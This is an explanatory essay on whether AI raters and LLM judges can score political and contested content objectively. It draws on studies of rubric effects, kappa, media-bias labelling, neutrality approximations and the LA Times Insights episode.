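# Can AI Scoring of Political and Contested Content Be Objective Across Viewpoints?

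## What AI content scoring is and what "objective" can mean

AI content scoring uses software to give a piece of content a score or label, a job that editors, fact-checkers and survey panels otherwise do by hand. Any automated system that does this is an AI rater. Some AI raters are classifiers, programs that learn from examples people have already labelled. Others are large language models that grade each text against a rubric (written criteria plus a scale). Researchers call a language model in that role an LLM judge, or grader. LLM judges are common well outside politics, and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points to hundreds of documented deployments. But people who disagree about politics often disagree about how political content should be scored, so a rater of such content is easily accused of having somebody's editorial views built in.

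Raters score several different things. One is the reliability of a whole outlet. NewsGuard scores news outlets out of 100 and sells the scores to advertisers and AI companies, according to Sibarium (2026) in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, a critical article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon. Another is the slant of a single article, meaning how far it favours one political side. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine language models label 12,000 news articles as left, right or centre. Raters also score the truth of a claim, the quality of an argument, and the even-handedness of another AI system's answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of even-handedness, and Andrew Hall notes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that both companies used their own models to do the grading.

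A good score on one of these is weak evidence of a good score on the others. A careful outlet can publish a slanted article, a slanted article can contain only true claims, and a bad argument can use only true claims.

### How an article gets its score

Before a model processes a newspaper article reporting that restaurants cut staff after a city raised its minimum wage, somebody has decided that the rater covers news as well as opinion, that this outlet is in scope, and that the headline counts as part of the text. Somebody has also decided whether to include the outlet's name, which is a source cue (information about who wrote or published a text). Kennedy and colleagues supplied only the headline and body, and they selected articles so that a third carried each label. Equal thirds make a clean test, but real news feeds rarely divide that way, and a rater's error rate on one mix of articles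 may not hold for another.

Even when the criterion is whether an article is true, the operator must decide what counts against it, and a careless decision can seriously distort the scores. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a test of AI agents working as a team, in which the researchers wanted to count the falsehoods that agents asserted. The judge instead flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, so it marked down agents for reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges made the same error when the researchers scored them the same way, so using a better model did not fix the problem. Such a judge would also mark down a news article that quotes a politician's false claim in order to correct it.

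The rubric turns the criterion into levels. If the top level requires evidence for the main claims, the minimum-wage article may earn a 4 out of 5. If it requires similar space for both sides, the same article may earn a 2. The rubric's layout can also affect scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) kept a set of chatbot answers the same and changed only the scoring prompt. Reversing or shuffling the order of the five levels, or replacing the numerals with letter grades or Roman numerals, changed between 16% and 28% of the scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o, mostly by a single point. Adding a sample answer marked as worth 5 changed about 46%, though some of those changes may be improvements, since earlier research found that sample answers make judges more accurate. GPT-4o is now an old model and none of the text was political, but the results show that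 two people who agree on every criterion can still get different scores if they format their rubrics differently.

Scores also depend on the choice of model and the rest of the prompt. Given identical instructions, the nine models in Kennedy and colleagues' test matched the reference labels on anywhere from 33.5% to 48.0% of articles, and all the commercial ones leaned towards "center". Choosing a model therefore partly means choosing its labeling tendencies. Worked examples in the prompt can shift scores too. Li and colleagues began their research after they added one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt of a judge for a financial assistant and saw the scores of unrelated answers change.

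The model returns a number, say 3. A person has decided whether 3 means "mixed" or "unreliable", and where the cut-off lies.

When there is more than one score, the operator combines them. The operator may take a majority vote over several runs, or average the scores of an outlet's articles into one grade after choosing how much weight to give each article. An average can hide disagreement between groups. Hall and two co-authors showed AI answers on contentious topics to a representative sample of Americans and averaged their ratings of slant. Republicans saw more left-wing slant in the answers than Democrats and Independents did, a difference that is visible when the ratings are broken down by party but not in the overall average.

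Finally, the score may become a label for readers, like the viewpoint labels that the Los Angeles Times began adding to opinion pieces in 2025. It may also move the article up or down a feed, determine whether ads appear near it, or be used to audit the outlet or an AI system. Each use makes a different kind of mistake more harmful. An advertiser who fears embarrassment can tolerate many false alarms, while a newspaper that prints the label next to its own columnists' work probably can't. The cut-off should therefore depend on the use, so a score built for one purpose may not suit another.

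### Five senses of "objective"

People who call a rater objective, or deny that it is, may have any of five properties in mind.

| Sense | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The score matches a fact that people can establish independently | Many contested questions have no such fact |
| Reliable | The same text gets the same score again, from the same rater or a different one | The score may be wrong every time |
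| Viewpoint-invariant | The score stays the same when only the political side of the content changes | A rater that ignores the content also passes |
| Acceptable across viewpoints | People of opposed politics each regard the score as fair | They may share a mistake |
| Procedural | Anyone who follows the fixed, public rules gets the same score | Somebody chose the rules |

A rater that labels every article "center" would be perfectly reliable and easy to describe. It would also be viewpoint-invariant, since a left-wing article and its right-wing mirror image would get the same label. But it would be useless, because it would be accurate only when an article happened to be centrist. The weakest model in Kennedy and colleagues' test, Ministral 3, did about as well as this rater would have done on the same articles.

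*The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (Heather Douglas, 2004) distinguishes eight senses of objectivity and argues that none reduces to another. On Douglas's account, they share a call to trust: "I endorse this and you should too." Douglas also separates three attitudes to values, a distinction that is useful for raters. Detachment means not using values in place of evidence, so a rater fails it by marking down the minimum-wage article because the rater's designers dislike the finding. Value-freedom means keeping values out of the reasoning entirely. Douglas rejects it as an ideal because somebody always has to decide which errors are worse, and hiding that decision only stops other people from examining it. Value-neutrality means taking a balanced position across the range of values in play. Douglas thinks it suits legitimate disputes, such as jobs against environmental harm, but not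 a range with racism at one end.

An answer can also be neutral but inaccurate. Hall recalls that when Google's Gemini was asked in February 2024 whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had done society more harm, its answer left the judgment to the individual. A rater that scored only neutrality would have rated that answer highly.

People who build raters are drawn most to the procedural sense of objectivity, because fixed rules seem to keep out anyone's opinion. The historian Theodore Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, treats impersonal rules as a response to distrust, which institutions adopt when outsiders will no longer accept their judgement. In his best example, two American agencies, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive said the choice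 between them should depend on the balance of flood-control and irrigation benefits. The agencies calculated benefits differently and got contradictory results, and they fought openly for more than a decade. Officials concluded that they needed one uniform method. A uniform method can end such a dispute without being correct. Douglas makes the general point that a rigid procedure removes individual judgement but not values, which still enter through the choice of inputs and thresholds.

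Agreement among opponents seems to be stronger evidence of objectivity, though how they reach it matters. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), the philosopher Helen Longino sets out four conditions for a consensus to deserve credit. The community must have public forums for criticism, change its beliefs in response to that criticism, have public standards that critics can appeal to, and maintain equality of intellectual authority, so that consensus does not come from power or from shutting dissenters out. Polling Democrats and Republicans separately does not meet these conditions, because they can agree without anyone having to answer an objection. Longino adds in *How Values Can Be Good for Science* (2004) that even when a community argues properly, assumptions that every member shares go unchallenged, and discussion may reinforce them. An American panel balanced between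 left and right could therefore approve a score that rests on an assumption most foreign readers would reject.

### Reliability, validity and Cohen's kappa

Most published evidence about AI raters concerns reliability, which is how far repeated ratings or different raters agree. Validity is how far a score measures what it is supposed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that random error is a problem of reliability and systematic error is a problem of validity. Systematic error is the concern in political scoring, because a rater that takes half a point off every conservative article can still be highly reliable.

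Norman and colleagues found a non-political example of scoring that was consistent but biased. They had LLM judges choose the better of two answers and presented each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate was 19 percentage points away from one half, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 12.5 points away. Rerunning either judge would not have revealed this bias, because both repeated their verdicts almost perfectly, with test-retest reliability of at least 0.95.

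Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose a two-part test of validity. A valid judge's verdict must stay the same when an edit leaves the quality being judged unchanged, and must change when an edit alters that quality. A judge that always gave the same verdict would pass only the first part. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether scientific claims overreach their evidence, using small edits such as turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins. Human annotators decided which edits made a claim overreach. With cut-offs set so that the judges seldom changed a verdict without cause, verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed under only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. A political rater could likewise pass a test that uses mirrored pairs, which are texts alike in form and quality that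 argue for opposite sides, and still miss real differences in quality, because such pairs test only whether the score stays the same.

To check a rater against people, researchers compare its scores with reference ratings, a set of human judgements that they treat as the standard. Raw percentage agreement flatters the rater, since some matches happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

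Chance agreement is what two raters would reach if each handed out labels at random in its usual proportions. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than luck. In Kennedy and colleagues' test the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the label from AllSides, a company that rates media bias, on 48.0% of articles. The three labels were equally common, so luck alone gives 33.3%, and

κ = (0.480 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.22

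which is weak. The always-"center" rater matches 33.3% of the labels and gets a kappa of exactly 0.

Percent agreement and kappa can differ widely. Norman and colleagues report that a judge with "85% agreement" on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons, has a kappa of only about 0.48. The correction for chance agreement probably does not account for the whole gap. With two equally common labels, that correction alone would turn 85% agreement into a kappa of 0.70. The 85% figure also leaves out comparisons that the human raters called a tie.

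Any flaws in the reference ratings also affect kappa. Most of the commercial models agreed with one another far better than with AllSides, but kappa does not show whether the models or AllSides were mistaken. Kennedy and colleagues could not confirm that their prompt matched the guidance behind the AllSides labels, and they treat those labels as a practical reference rather than the truth. Hall goes further and holds that contested issues have no ground truth, only relative differences between answers.

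### Three positions and four questions

Three positions on AI scoring of political content rest on different senses of "objective". The first is that AI scores can be objective, because a model can apply the same written criteria to every text, whichever side it takes, and outsiders can test whether it does. The opposing position is that every score contains an editorial judgement, because people chose the criterion, the rubric, the model and the reference ratings, and automation only makes those choices harder to see. The third is to stop looking for a neutral judge and base the score on agreement across viewpoints. Bridging, for example, scores content by how much approval it gets from people who usually disagree with each other.

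Their supporters part over four questions:

- Can a model rate a text without also rating its conclusion or its source?
- Whose judgement counts as the right answer when people check the rater?
- If left-wing and right-wing content get unequal scores, is the rater biased, or does the content differ?
- When several AI graders agree, what does their agreement prove?

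## The case that AI scores can be objective

The argument for objective AI scoring usually starts from the weaknesses of human raters. Three people hired to rate a newspaper's opinion pieces bring three sets of political views, and each may read the hundredth piece less carefully than the first. Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, lists the usual complaints about human coders, who label texts for researchers: they are slow, expensive, biased and prone to fatigue. Some scholars call language models subjective black boxes, and Törnberg replies that human coders are black boxes too. Social scientists addressed that problem by writing detailed instructions, having several people code the same texts and measuring how far they agreed. Researchers can apply the same methods to a model.

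Models also make some checks easier. A model gets the same rubric with every article and does not tire. Anyone with the prompt and the model can rerun the scoring, and if users can download the model, no company can change it between runs. To test for bias, an auditor can swap the parties in an article and resubmit it. The model will not remember the first version, whereas a person would probably notice the swap. The operator can also revise the prompt until the scores match those of people whom both sides trust. Supporters can therefore accept that models have political leanings, provided that tests can detect them and the operator can correct for them.

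Whether AI scores can be objective depends largely on what the rater scores. Andrew Hall, an adviser to Forum AI, argues in the company's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* that checking whether an answer takes the side you like "confuses partisanship for truth". Hall would score how an answer handles evidence. A good answer acknowledges the limits of the AI's knowledge, matches its confidence to the evidence and, on contested issues, gives the strongest version of each side. It engages as readily with one side as with the other, is equally up to date on both, and says when the evidence is overwhelming. Hall's example of a bad answer is ChatGPT's explanation of why the United States and Israel had bombed Iran, which used only Al Jazeera's reporting. Supporters and opponents of the bombing could agree that one outlet is too few, and this is probably the most persuasive part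 of the case. The criterion about overwhelming evidence is harder to apply, because opposing sides often disagree about whether the evidence is overwhelming.

### Forum AI's expert-calibrated judges

Forum AI builds LLM judges that score AI systems' answers to political questions, and presents itself as independent of AI companies and government. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes how it builds these judges.

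Staff first collect topics and questions, using a wide range of online data to find out what people ask chatbots about politics. They then hold long interviews with experts from national intelligence, journalism, academic research and foreign policy, a team that Forum AI calls bipartisan. Interviewers ask what a good answer looks like and how the expert would check a chatbot's answer for evidence, range of sources, neutrality and confidence. Staff turn these interviews into written criteria.

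The experts then try the criteria on real model answers. Staff work with them to find ambiguous wording, cases the criteria miss, and places where experts apply the same criterion in good faith but reach different conclusions. They rewrite the criteria, collect more scores and measure how far the experts agree, repeating this until the experts score consistently and recognise the results as what they would have concluded on their own.

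Forum AI brings in the LLM judge only at this point. It calibrates the judge on the experts' scores and the reasoning behind them, though the post does not explain whether that means retraining the model or putting the material in its prompt. The reasoning should help because a score alone does not show why an expert gave it. A 2 out of 5 could reflect thin sourcing or overconfidence, and a judge calibrated only on scores might instead learn to penalize short answers. The reasoning should also carry over better than scores to a news event that no expert has scored yet. Staff compare the judge's scores with the experts' and adjust the system until the two correlate strongly. They build a separate judge for each difficult political area.

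Forum AI cautions that the judge captures the "central tendency" of expert judgement, and that its score will sometimes be one defensible position among several. The centre can be misleading when experts split. If three experts give an answer 2 and three give it 4, a judge that follows the centre will return a 3, which none of them chose. The company sends the hardest cases to a bipartisan panel and to its own leadership team. It does not explain how the system recognises a hard case, which matters because a 3 from a split looks the same as a 3 that every expert supports.

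Neither post gives any validation figures, such as how many experts took part, how closely they agreed or how well the judges matched them. Hall promises results in later posts, but concedes that there is little published evidence for the validity of LLM judges on the hardest political questions. The most useful figure will be how well the judge matches the experts on answers that staff did not use to tune it. The experts' agreement in the first round of scoring would also be useful, because staff keep revising the criteria until the experts agree. High agreement in the last round therefore partly reflects when staff chose to stop. Staff may also have reached it by dropping the criteria that divided the experts politically.

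### The Media Bias Detector

The Media Bias Detector, which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania run, is much better documented. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi et al., 2025) describes a system that visits the homepages of 21 news outlets, from HuffPost to Breitbart, five times a day and labels the 20 most prominent articles on each. Software first removes advertisements and most mentions of the publisher to keep an article's source from influencing its labels.

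The software collects each article's headline, text, date and position on the page. Language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o, supply the labels below, extract quotations and help group articles about the same event.

| Label | What the model returns | Who checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | One of 36 topics | Annotators, on over 2,500 articles | 86.5% correct |
| Subtopic | One of 194 subtopics | The same annotators | 83.1% correct |
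| Lean | A score from −5 (Democratic) to +5 (Republican), with a reason | Three doctoral students, on 50 articles | 73% agree, 13% somewhat agree |
| Tone | A score from −5 (negative) to +5 (positive), with a reason | The same students | 78% agree, 15% somewhat agree |
| Article type | Report, analysis or opinion | The same students | 91% agree |
| Sentence type | Fact, opinion, borderline, quote or other | Other annotators, on 2,190 sentences | 89% correct |
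| Sentence tone | Positive, negative or neutral | The same annotators | 97% correct |
| Sentence focus | Which party the sentence refers to | The same annotators | 90% correct |

A "fact" in this system is any sentence that has the form of a factual claim. Nobody checks whether the claim is correct, and none of the other labels measures truth either.

The figures for lean need some care because the students read GPT-4o's explanation and score before giving their own view. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that this can pull people towards the model's answer, but they defend it on the grounds that readers of the dashboard will also see a label and decide whether it makes sense. *Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same tool, adds that reasonable people often disagree about an article's lean, so no single human label can serve as the truth. Both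 points are fair, but the result shows only that the students found about 86% of the lean labels at least somewhat acceptable. They might have matched the model much less often if they had scored the articles without seeing its answers.

According to the Media Bias Detector's *Methodology*, research assistants also regularly score the lean and tone of a sample of articles without seeing GPT's labels. The page does not report how often they agree with the model, which would be more informative than the published figure.

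The same page shows that "lean" means something broader than favouring a party. GPT tends to label stories about reproductive rights as Democratic, on the grounds that Democratic voters care more about the subject, even if the story mentions neither party and advocates nothing. The prompt, however, is a question about which party the article is "supporting". A reader who took the label as a measure of one-sidedness would therefore misjudge a balanced report on abortion law.

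The Penn team seems aware of this risk and declines to give any article or outlet a "bias score". Haider and colleagues argue that many contentious issues have no objective truth from which to measure bias, so they measure lean and tone and compare outlets with one another. They also say they cannot rule out bias in GPT-4o's ratings or in the human ones.

Comparing scores gives some protection against a biased rater. If GPT-4o placed everything one point too far left, the gap between Fox News and CNN would stay the same. The team used such a comparison to find that, in 2024, headlines leaned slightly more Republican than the articles beneath them. Headlines and articles had about the same average tone, which suggests that the shift in lean did not come simply from headlines being short. The protection fails, though, if the model's error is larger for one side than the other.

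The system also leaves one label out. The team does not score the lean of individual sentences, because those ratings did not appear reliable.

### Models as coders of political text

Political scientists have found that they can use unreliable sentence scores by averaging many of them. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) asked models to place a tweet or a sentence on a scale from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). A model could also answer that the text had no political content. To place a senator or a party manifesto, they averaged the scores of the senator's tweets or the manifesto's sentences.

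The arithmetic shows what averaging can and cannot fix. Suppose that each score is

score = true position + b + e

where b is an error that the model makes on every text and e is a random error that differs from text to text. If the random errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 points, then averaging 100 texts cuts the random part to 20/√100, or 2 points. But b is still there in full, however many texts go into the average.

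Le Mens and Gallego ran four tests, using models that were available in May 2024:

- They compared scores for 899 tweets by members of Congress with the average ratings of 597 people recruited online.
- They placed 98 senators using 100 tweets each, and compared the results with a standard left-right score based on the senators' votes.
- They placed 18 British party manifestos on economic and social policy, and compared the results with political scientists' coding of the same sentences.
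- They placed 36 speeches from a European Parliament debate on state subsidies, which members gave in 10 languages, and compared the results with crowd workers' coding of translations.

The best models' scores correlated above 0.90 with these benchmarks. These models generally did better than classifiers trained on large research datasets, including about a million tweets from members of Congress. On single tweets, the best models were as accurate as the average of about four human coders. Scoring 900 tweets with GPT-4 cost $1.50, while the human ratings cost £1,626.

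These results are stronger than they might look because GPT-4 cannot have memorised the tweets, which date from after its training data ended. The senators' votes also don't depend on anyone's reading of their tweets, so in that test the model did more than copy the habits of human coders.

Törnberg also had GPT-4 guess a politician's party from one tweet, a task whose correct answers do not depend on human opinion. On 500 American tweets, half from each party, GPT-4 was right 93.4% of the time. Three researchers with doctorates in political science or related fields averaged 83.0%, and their majority vote reached 86.0%. Selected crowd workers averaged 80.4%. GPT-4's errors were fairly even between the two parties, which is more direct evidence of balance than a high correlation would be. It beat the trained classifiers in all 11 countries studied, although in some the gap was too small to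 rule out chance.

These tweets were posted before elections, and the American examples Törnberg quotes date from the 2020 campaign. GPT-4's training data runs to September 2021, so it may include some of them.

GPT-4 sometimes succeeded by using associations that a fair rater should perhaps ignore. One tweet said that Down Syndrome Awareness Month helps people see the vital role that people with Down syndrome play in their communities. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed that a Democrat had written it. GPT-4 correctly chose Republican, and when Törnberg asked why, it connected the message with opposition to abortion. Törnberg warns that such explanations may be rationalisations after the fact. A model that can do this, however it does it, can often work out who is speaking after an operator has removed the name.

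Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, had models summarise what each party's manifesto said about six policy areas and then score the party's position. The scores typically correlated with expert surveys at 0.87 to 0.92, close to how well two separate expert surveys would agree. When the team repeated the work three months later with the same models, the correlation between the new and old scores was above 0.95. Three families of downloadable models (DeepSeek, Llama and Gemma) gave consistent results.

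The models did worse on decentralisation. Benoit and colleagues suggest that parties avoid stating unpopular positions on it, so a manifesto reveals less than experts already know about the party. That is plausible, and it means a model can read a text correctly and still disagree with experts who are rating the party's reputation.

Models may also do well on manifestos because they recognise the party. In *Mapping aideology*, Di Leo gave GPT-3.5 only the names and countries of European parties and asked which of each pair was more right-wing. The resulting ranking closely matched expert ratings. A model that recognised a manifesto's author could therefore score well while making little use of the text. This is less likely with Le Mens and Gallego's method because it gives the model one sentence or tweet at a time.

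Other researchers have compared models with human coders on a wider range of tasks. Ornstein and Truscott registered their analyses in advance and found that models performed about as well as experts and crowd workers, at a fraction of the cost. Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, in *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, tested five tasks on Spanish news articles, including identifying political criticism. Models matched expert annotations more closely than outsourced coders did. An earlier study, *Chatbots Are Not Reliable Text Annotators* (2023), found instead that trained classifiers consistently beat ChatGPT and open models at simple yes-or-no labelling of tweets from US news media, and that the models' performance varied a lot between tasks. That study used early models, and most of the later evidence goes against it, but the variation between tasks is still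 a good reason to test a model on the exact job it will do.

### Position and quality

Together, these studies are strong evidence that models can place a politician's text relative to others. But the usual measure, correlation, does not show whether the scores are centred in the right place. If a model put every text exactly 10 points to the left of where experts put it, the correlation would still be 1. If it shifted only Republican texts by 10 points, the correlation could stay very high because the two parties are far apart. Checking the correlation within each party would not reveal the error either, because every Republican text would have shifted by the same amount.

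News is also harder to place than politicians' own words. Even the best model in Kennedy and colleagues' test agreed only weakly with the AllSides labels. Haider and colleagues found that most sentences in news articles are neutral facts that mention no party, whereas politicians write to take sides. The benchmarks also differ, because a senator's votes are a matter of record while an AllSides label is a judgement about slant.

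"Left" and "right" may not have a settled meaning for some news coverage. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media*, ran about 22,000 BBC and Guardian articles on the wars in Ukraine and Gaza through three models. DeepSeek-V3 consistently labelled the coverage as left-leaning, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and an older type of classifier put it closer to the centre. The prompt for DeepSeek and Gemini did not define the labels. Le Mens and Gallego did not define them either and still got high correlations. But their tweets came from members of Congress, and the two American parties give "left" and "right" a fairly clear meaning that the words lack in a British newspaper's report from Gaza.

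Models that are good at identifying a text's political position can be bad at judging its quality. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of news outlets with those of Media Bias/Fact Check. Given only an outlet's name, Llama 3 70B correctly classified its lean as left, center or right 87.4% of the time. It correctly classified the quality of the outlet's factual reporting as low, mixed or high 56.5% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always answered "high" (57.1%). Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, was almost as accurate on lean (86.9%) but scored only 33.5% on factuality. All these models are now old, and a name is little evidence of factual accuracy. Llama's accuracy on factuality rose to 68% when the prompt also included summaries of the outlet's articles.

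Calibration to existing ratings helped more. Mujahid and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 eighteen questions about each outlet, then trained a simple classifier to predict Media Bias/Fact Check's labels from the answers. It was 80.6% accurate on factuality. Supporters of AI scoring can reasonably take this as evidence that a system can learn a standard of quality as well as outlets' political positions. But the standard came from Media Bias/Fact Check, so if that organisation is unfair to some outlets, a more accurate classifier will reproduce the unfairness more closely.

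## The case that every score contains an editorial judgement

People who doubt that AI scores can be objective think that every rater takes on somebody's standards, not just a classifier trained on Media Bias/Fact Check's labels. Their argument goes like this:

1. A score needs criteria and, if there are several, weights to combine them.
2. The choice of criteria and weights depends on what the chooser values.
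3. People of different politics hold different values.
4. So no score is neutral among them.

Suppose a rater scores news outlets from 0 to 1 on how well they correct their mistakes and how clearly they separate news from opinion. Outlet A is good at the first and mediocre at the second, and outlet B is the reverse.

| Outlet | Corrections | Separating news from opinion | Score at 70/30 | Score at 50/50 | Score at 30/70 |
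|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

A leads whenever corrections carry more than half the weight, and B leads whenever they carry less. A computer can calculate the scores correctly with either weighting, but no further facts about the two outlets can determine what the weight should be. Someone who thinks uncorrected errors do the most harm will prefer A, and someone who worries more about opinion passing as news will prefer B.

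The weights don't always matter, though. An outlet C that scored 0.4 on corrections and 0.3 on separation would come last under any weights, because A and B each score higher on both criteria. C's supporters would have to dispute the list of criteria instead, perhaps by asking for local reporting to count.

The third step also needs more support, because people who disagree about abortion and taxes may still agree about how much corrections matter. If Democrats and Republicans were each split evenly between 70/30 and 30/70, the choice of weights would be a value judgement but not a partisan one. To show political bias, the argument must also establish either that the two sides value the criteria differently or that their outlets tend to do well on different ones. For example, if most right-wing outlets resembled B, weights of 70/30 would lower right-wing scores even if nobody had chosen the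 weights for that reason.

### Approximating neutrality

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues make a broader argument, mostly about chatbots' answers. They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that nobody can fully achieve it, for several reasons. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so defending it means taking a position. Moderate views are political too, so the midpoint between left and right isn't neutral. Staying silent favours whichever side is stronger. Nobody can fully check for neutrality either, because the effects of an action are uncertain and other people's intentions are hidden. Training data and human feedback also carry biases, and a model whose answers are neutral on average can still give individual answers that are biased.

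The argument about the midpoint applies directly to AI raters. A rater that measures slant as distance from "center" treats moderate opinion as the standard. The argument about checking is less convincing, because an auditor who swaps the parties in an article doesn't have to predict effects or guess at anyone's intentions.

Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways for developers to approximate it.

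| Approximation | What it involves | Costs that Fisher and colleagues name |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | Frustrates users and can withhold information they need, such as their rights |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts without answering | Can confuse people, and the chosen fact may look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Somebody must decide what is reasonable; answers get long; weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
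| Output transparency | It answers and labels the answer's bias | The biased answer can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | It responds alike whoever is asking and whichever side the question concerns | Answers are generic, and any single answer may still be biased |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's own leaning | Can reinforce the user's biases, and takes extra computing to personalise |
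| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's known biases | The biases remain, and can sway even people who know about them |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among systems with different biases | Contradictory answers, information overload and room for unsafe systems |

They also judge each technique on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency. They credit uniform neutrality with all of these except user agency, and each of the other techniques with three.

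Several of these would work for raters. An operator could decline to score some articles, or publish what Fisher and colleagues call a "political nutrition label". The label would list a system's economic and social leanings separately, along with its sources of bias and the make-up of the team that built it. A rater might adapt reflective neutrality by letting readers set their own weights, so that a reader who cares most about corrections would see outlet A first.

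Fisher and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify thousands of chatbot answers and find out which techniques the chatbots already used. It classified about 21% of the answers from DeepSeek's R1 to political opinion questions as taking a side without disclosing it, compared with about 8% from Meta's Llama 3.3. It classified 99.3% of its own answers as presenting several views, and overall it came closest to the behaviour the researchers wanted. Two people checked 15 answers from each set of questions, with 75% agreement, which is a limited check on a model that was grading itself alongside its competitors. Still, the researchers evidently thought an imperfect rater of political bias was worth having, which fits their view that neutrality comes in degrees.

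### Whether aligned models must lean left

That argument does not imply that the unavoidable bias always favours the same side. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that it always favours the left. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers align it by training it further to be helpful, harmless and honest. Hagendorff claims that a model that is harmless and honest must lean left.

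Hagendorff argues that developers implement harmlessness through rules against hate speech, harassment and exclusion, and that these rules express progressive ideas of fairness and inclusion. The developers' guidelines leave out values that conservatives tend to stress, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. Hagendorff also argues that an honest model follows the best evidence, so it will disagree with people who deny climate change or the effectiveness of vaccines, and such denial is more common on the far right. The paper cites research in which making models more truthful moved them to the left. On this view, "bias" is the wrong word for the models' left-wing lean, and researchers who want to remove it are arguing against alignment itself.

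These premises don't show that the lean is inevitable. Hagendorff grants that one could imagine a "right-wing alignment" built on community, authority and sacredness. Hagendorff answers only that current alignment work leaves it out, but developers could change that. Hagendorff also thinks the lean comes mainly from the later training, not from the original text, which makes it even more a product of developers' choices. Meta has said it wants to remove bias from its models, and xAI has presented its Grok model as an "anti-woke" alternative. Hagendorff regards such efforts as contrary to alignment. But if a model stops counting as aligned as soon as it stops leaning left, the claim that aligned models lean left is true by definition and isn't evidence about what developers can build.

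Harmlessness has no fixed political content. Opponents of abortion think it gravely harms the unborn, while supporters of abortion rights think banning it gravely harms women. Both could sincerely tell a model to avoid harm but mean different things by it.

The argument from honesty is better. A rater of factual accuracy should mark down a false claim about vaccines whoever makes it, and if one side makes more such claims, that side will get lower scores. How often this happens varies by topic and country, depending on which falsehoods each side is currently repeating. Honesty also can't settle questions about values, such as how many lost jobs would be too many to accept for a higher minimum wage.

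The evidence for a general left lean also has problems. Hagendorff acknowledges that many of the studies use poor methods, especially those that give models multiple-choice questionnaires, and that models lean right on some topics. Hagendorff is persuaded by the number of studies that agree, but their agreement is less reassuring because so many of them rely on the same kind of questionnaire. A left-leaning answer to a questionnaire is also only indirect evidence of how the same model would score an article against a rubric.

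A weaker version of Hagendorff's argument seems right. Somebody at the AI company decided what counts as harm before any rater used the model, and an operator who picks that model adopts that decision, often without knowing what it was.

### Insights at the Los Angeles Times

Patrick Soon-Shiong, the medical entrepreneur who owns the Los Angeles Times, wanted its liberal opinion pages to reflect more points of view. In 2024 he blocked the paper's endorsement of Kamala Harris, and he talked of adding a "bias meter". On March 3, 2025, he announced Insights in *A letter to readers* (Soon-Shiong, 2025). The feature uses AI to place an opinion piece on the political spectrum, summarise its ideas and add different views on the topic. According to The Decoder, the labels run from "left" through "center" to "right", the ratings came from a partnership with a startup called Particle.News, and no journalist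 reviewed the output before publication.

The columnist Gustavo Arellano wrote a column marking 100 years since Anaheim, California, removed Ku Klux Klan members from its city council. Insights, the LA Times's AI tool, added a note that local histories sometimes presented the 1920s Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" responding to change, "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* reported that the paper removed Insights from the column the day after the tool launched.

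Many people took the note as a defence of the Klan, probably unfairly. Arellano pointed out that news reports had left out its last four words, which turn the sentence into a criticism of the local histories. B&T's *LA Times AI Tool Pulled* quotes a post in which he also said that the AI "actually got that right", because people in Orange County had been playing down the 1920s Klan since it existed. TheWrap's *The LA Times Has 'Moved On' From AI-Driven Bias Meter* reported that Hector Becerra, the LA Times's managing editor, told staff that the note had not defended the Klan but that its wording was almost backwards, so people misread it.

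Even if the note was accurate, it was a strange thing to put under a column about the Klan. Somebody had decided that opinion pieces should come with other views, and a model that follows this instruction will find another view of the Klan. A better model would not have settled whether the column needed one, because that is an editorial question. The instruction also has a political effect even if the software treats every column alike, because the opposing views on a mostly liberal opinion page will mostly be conservative.

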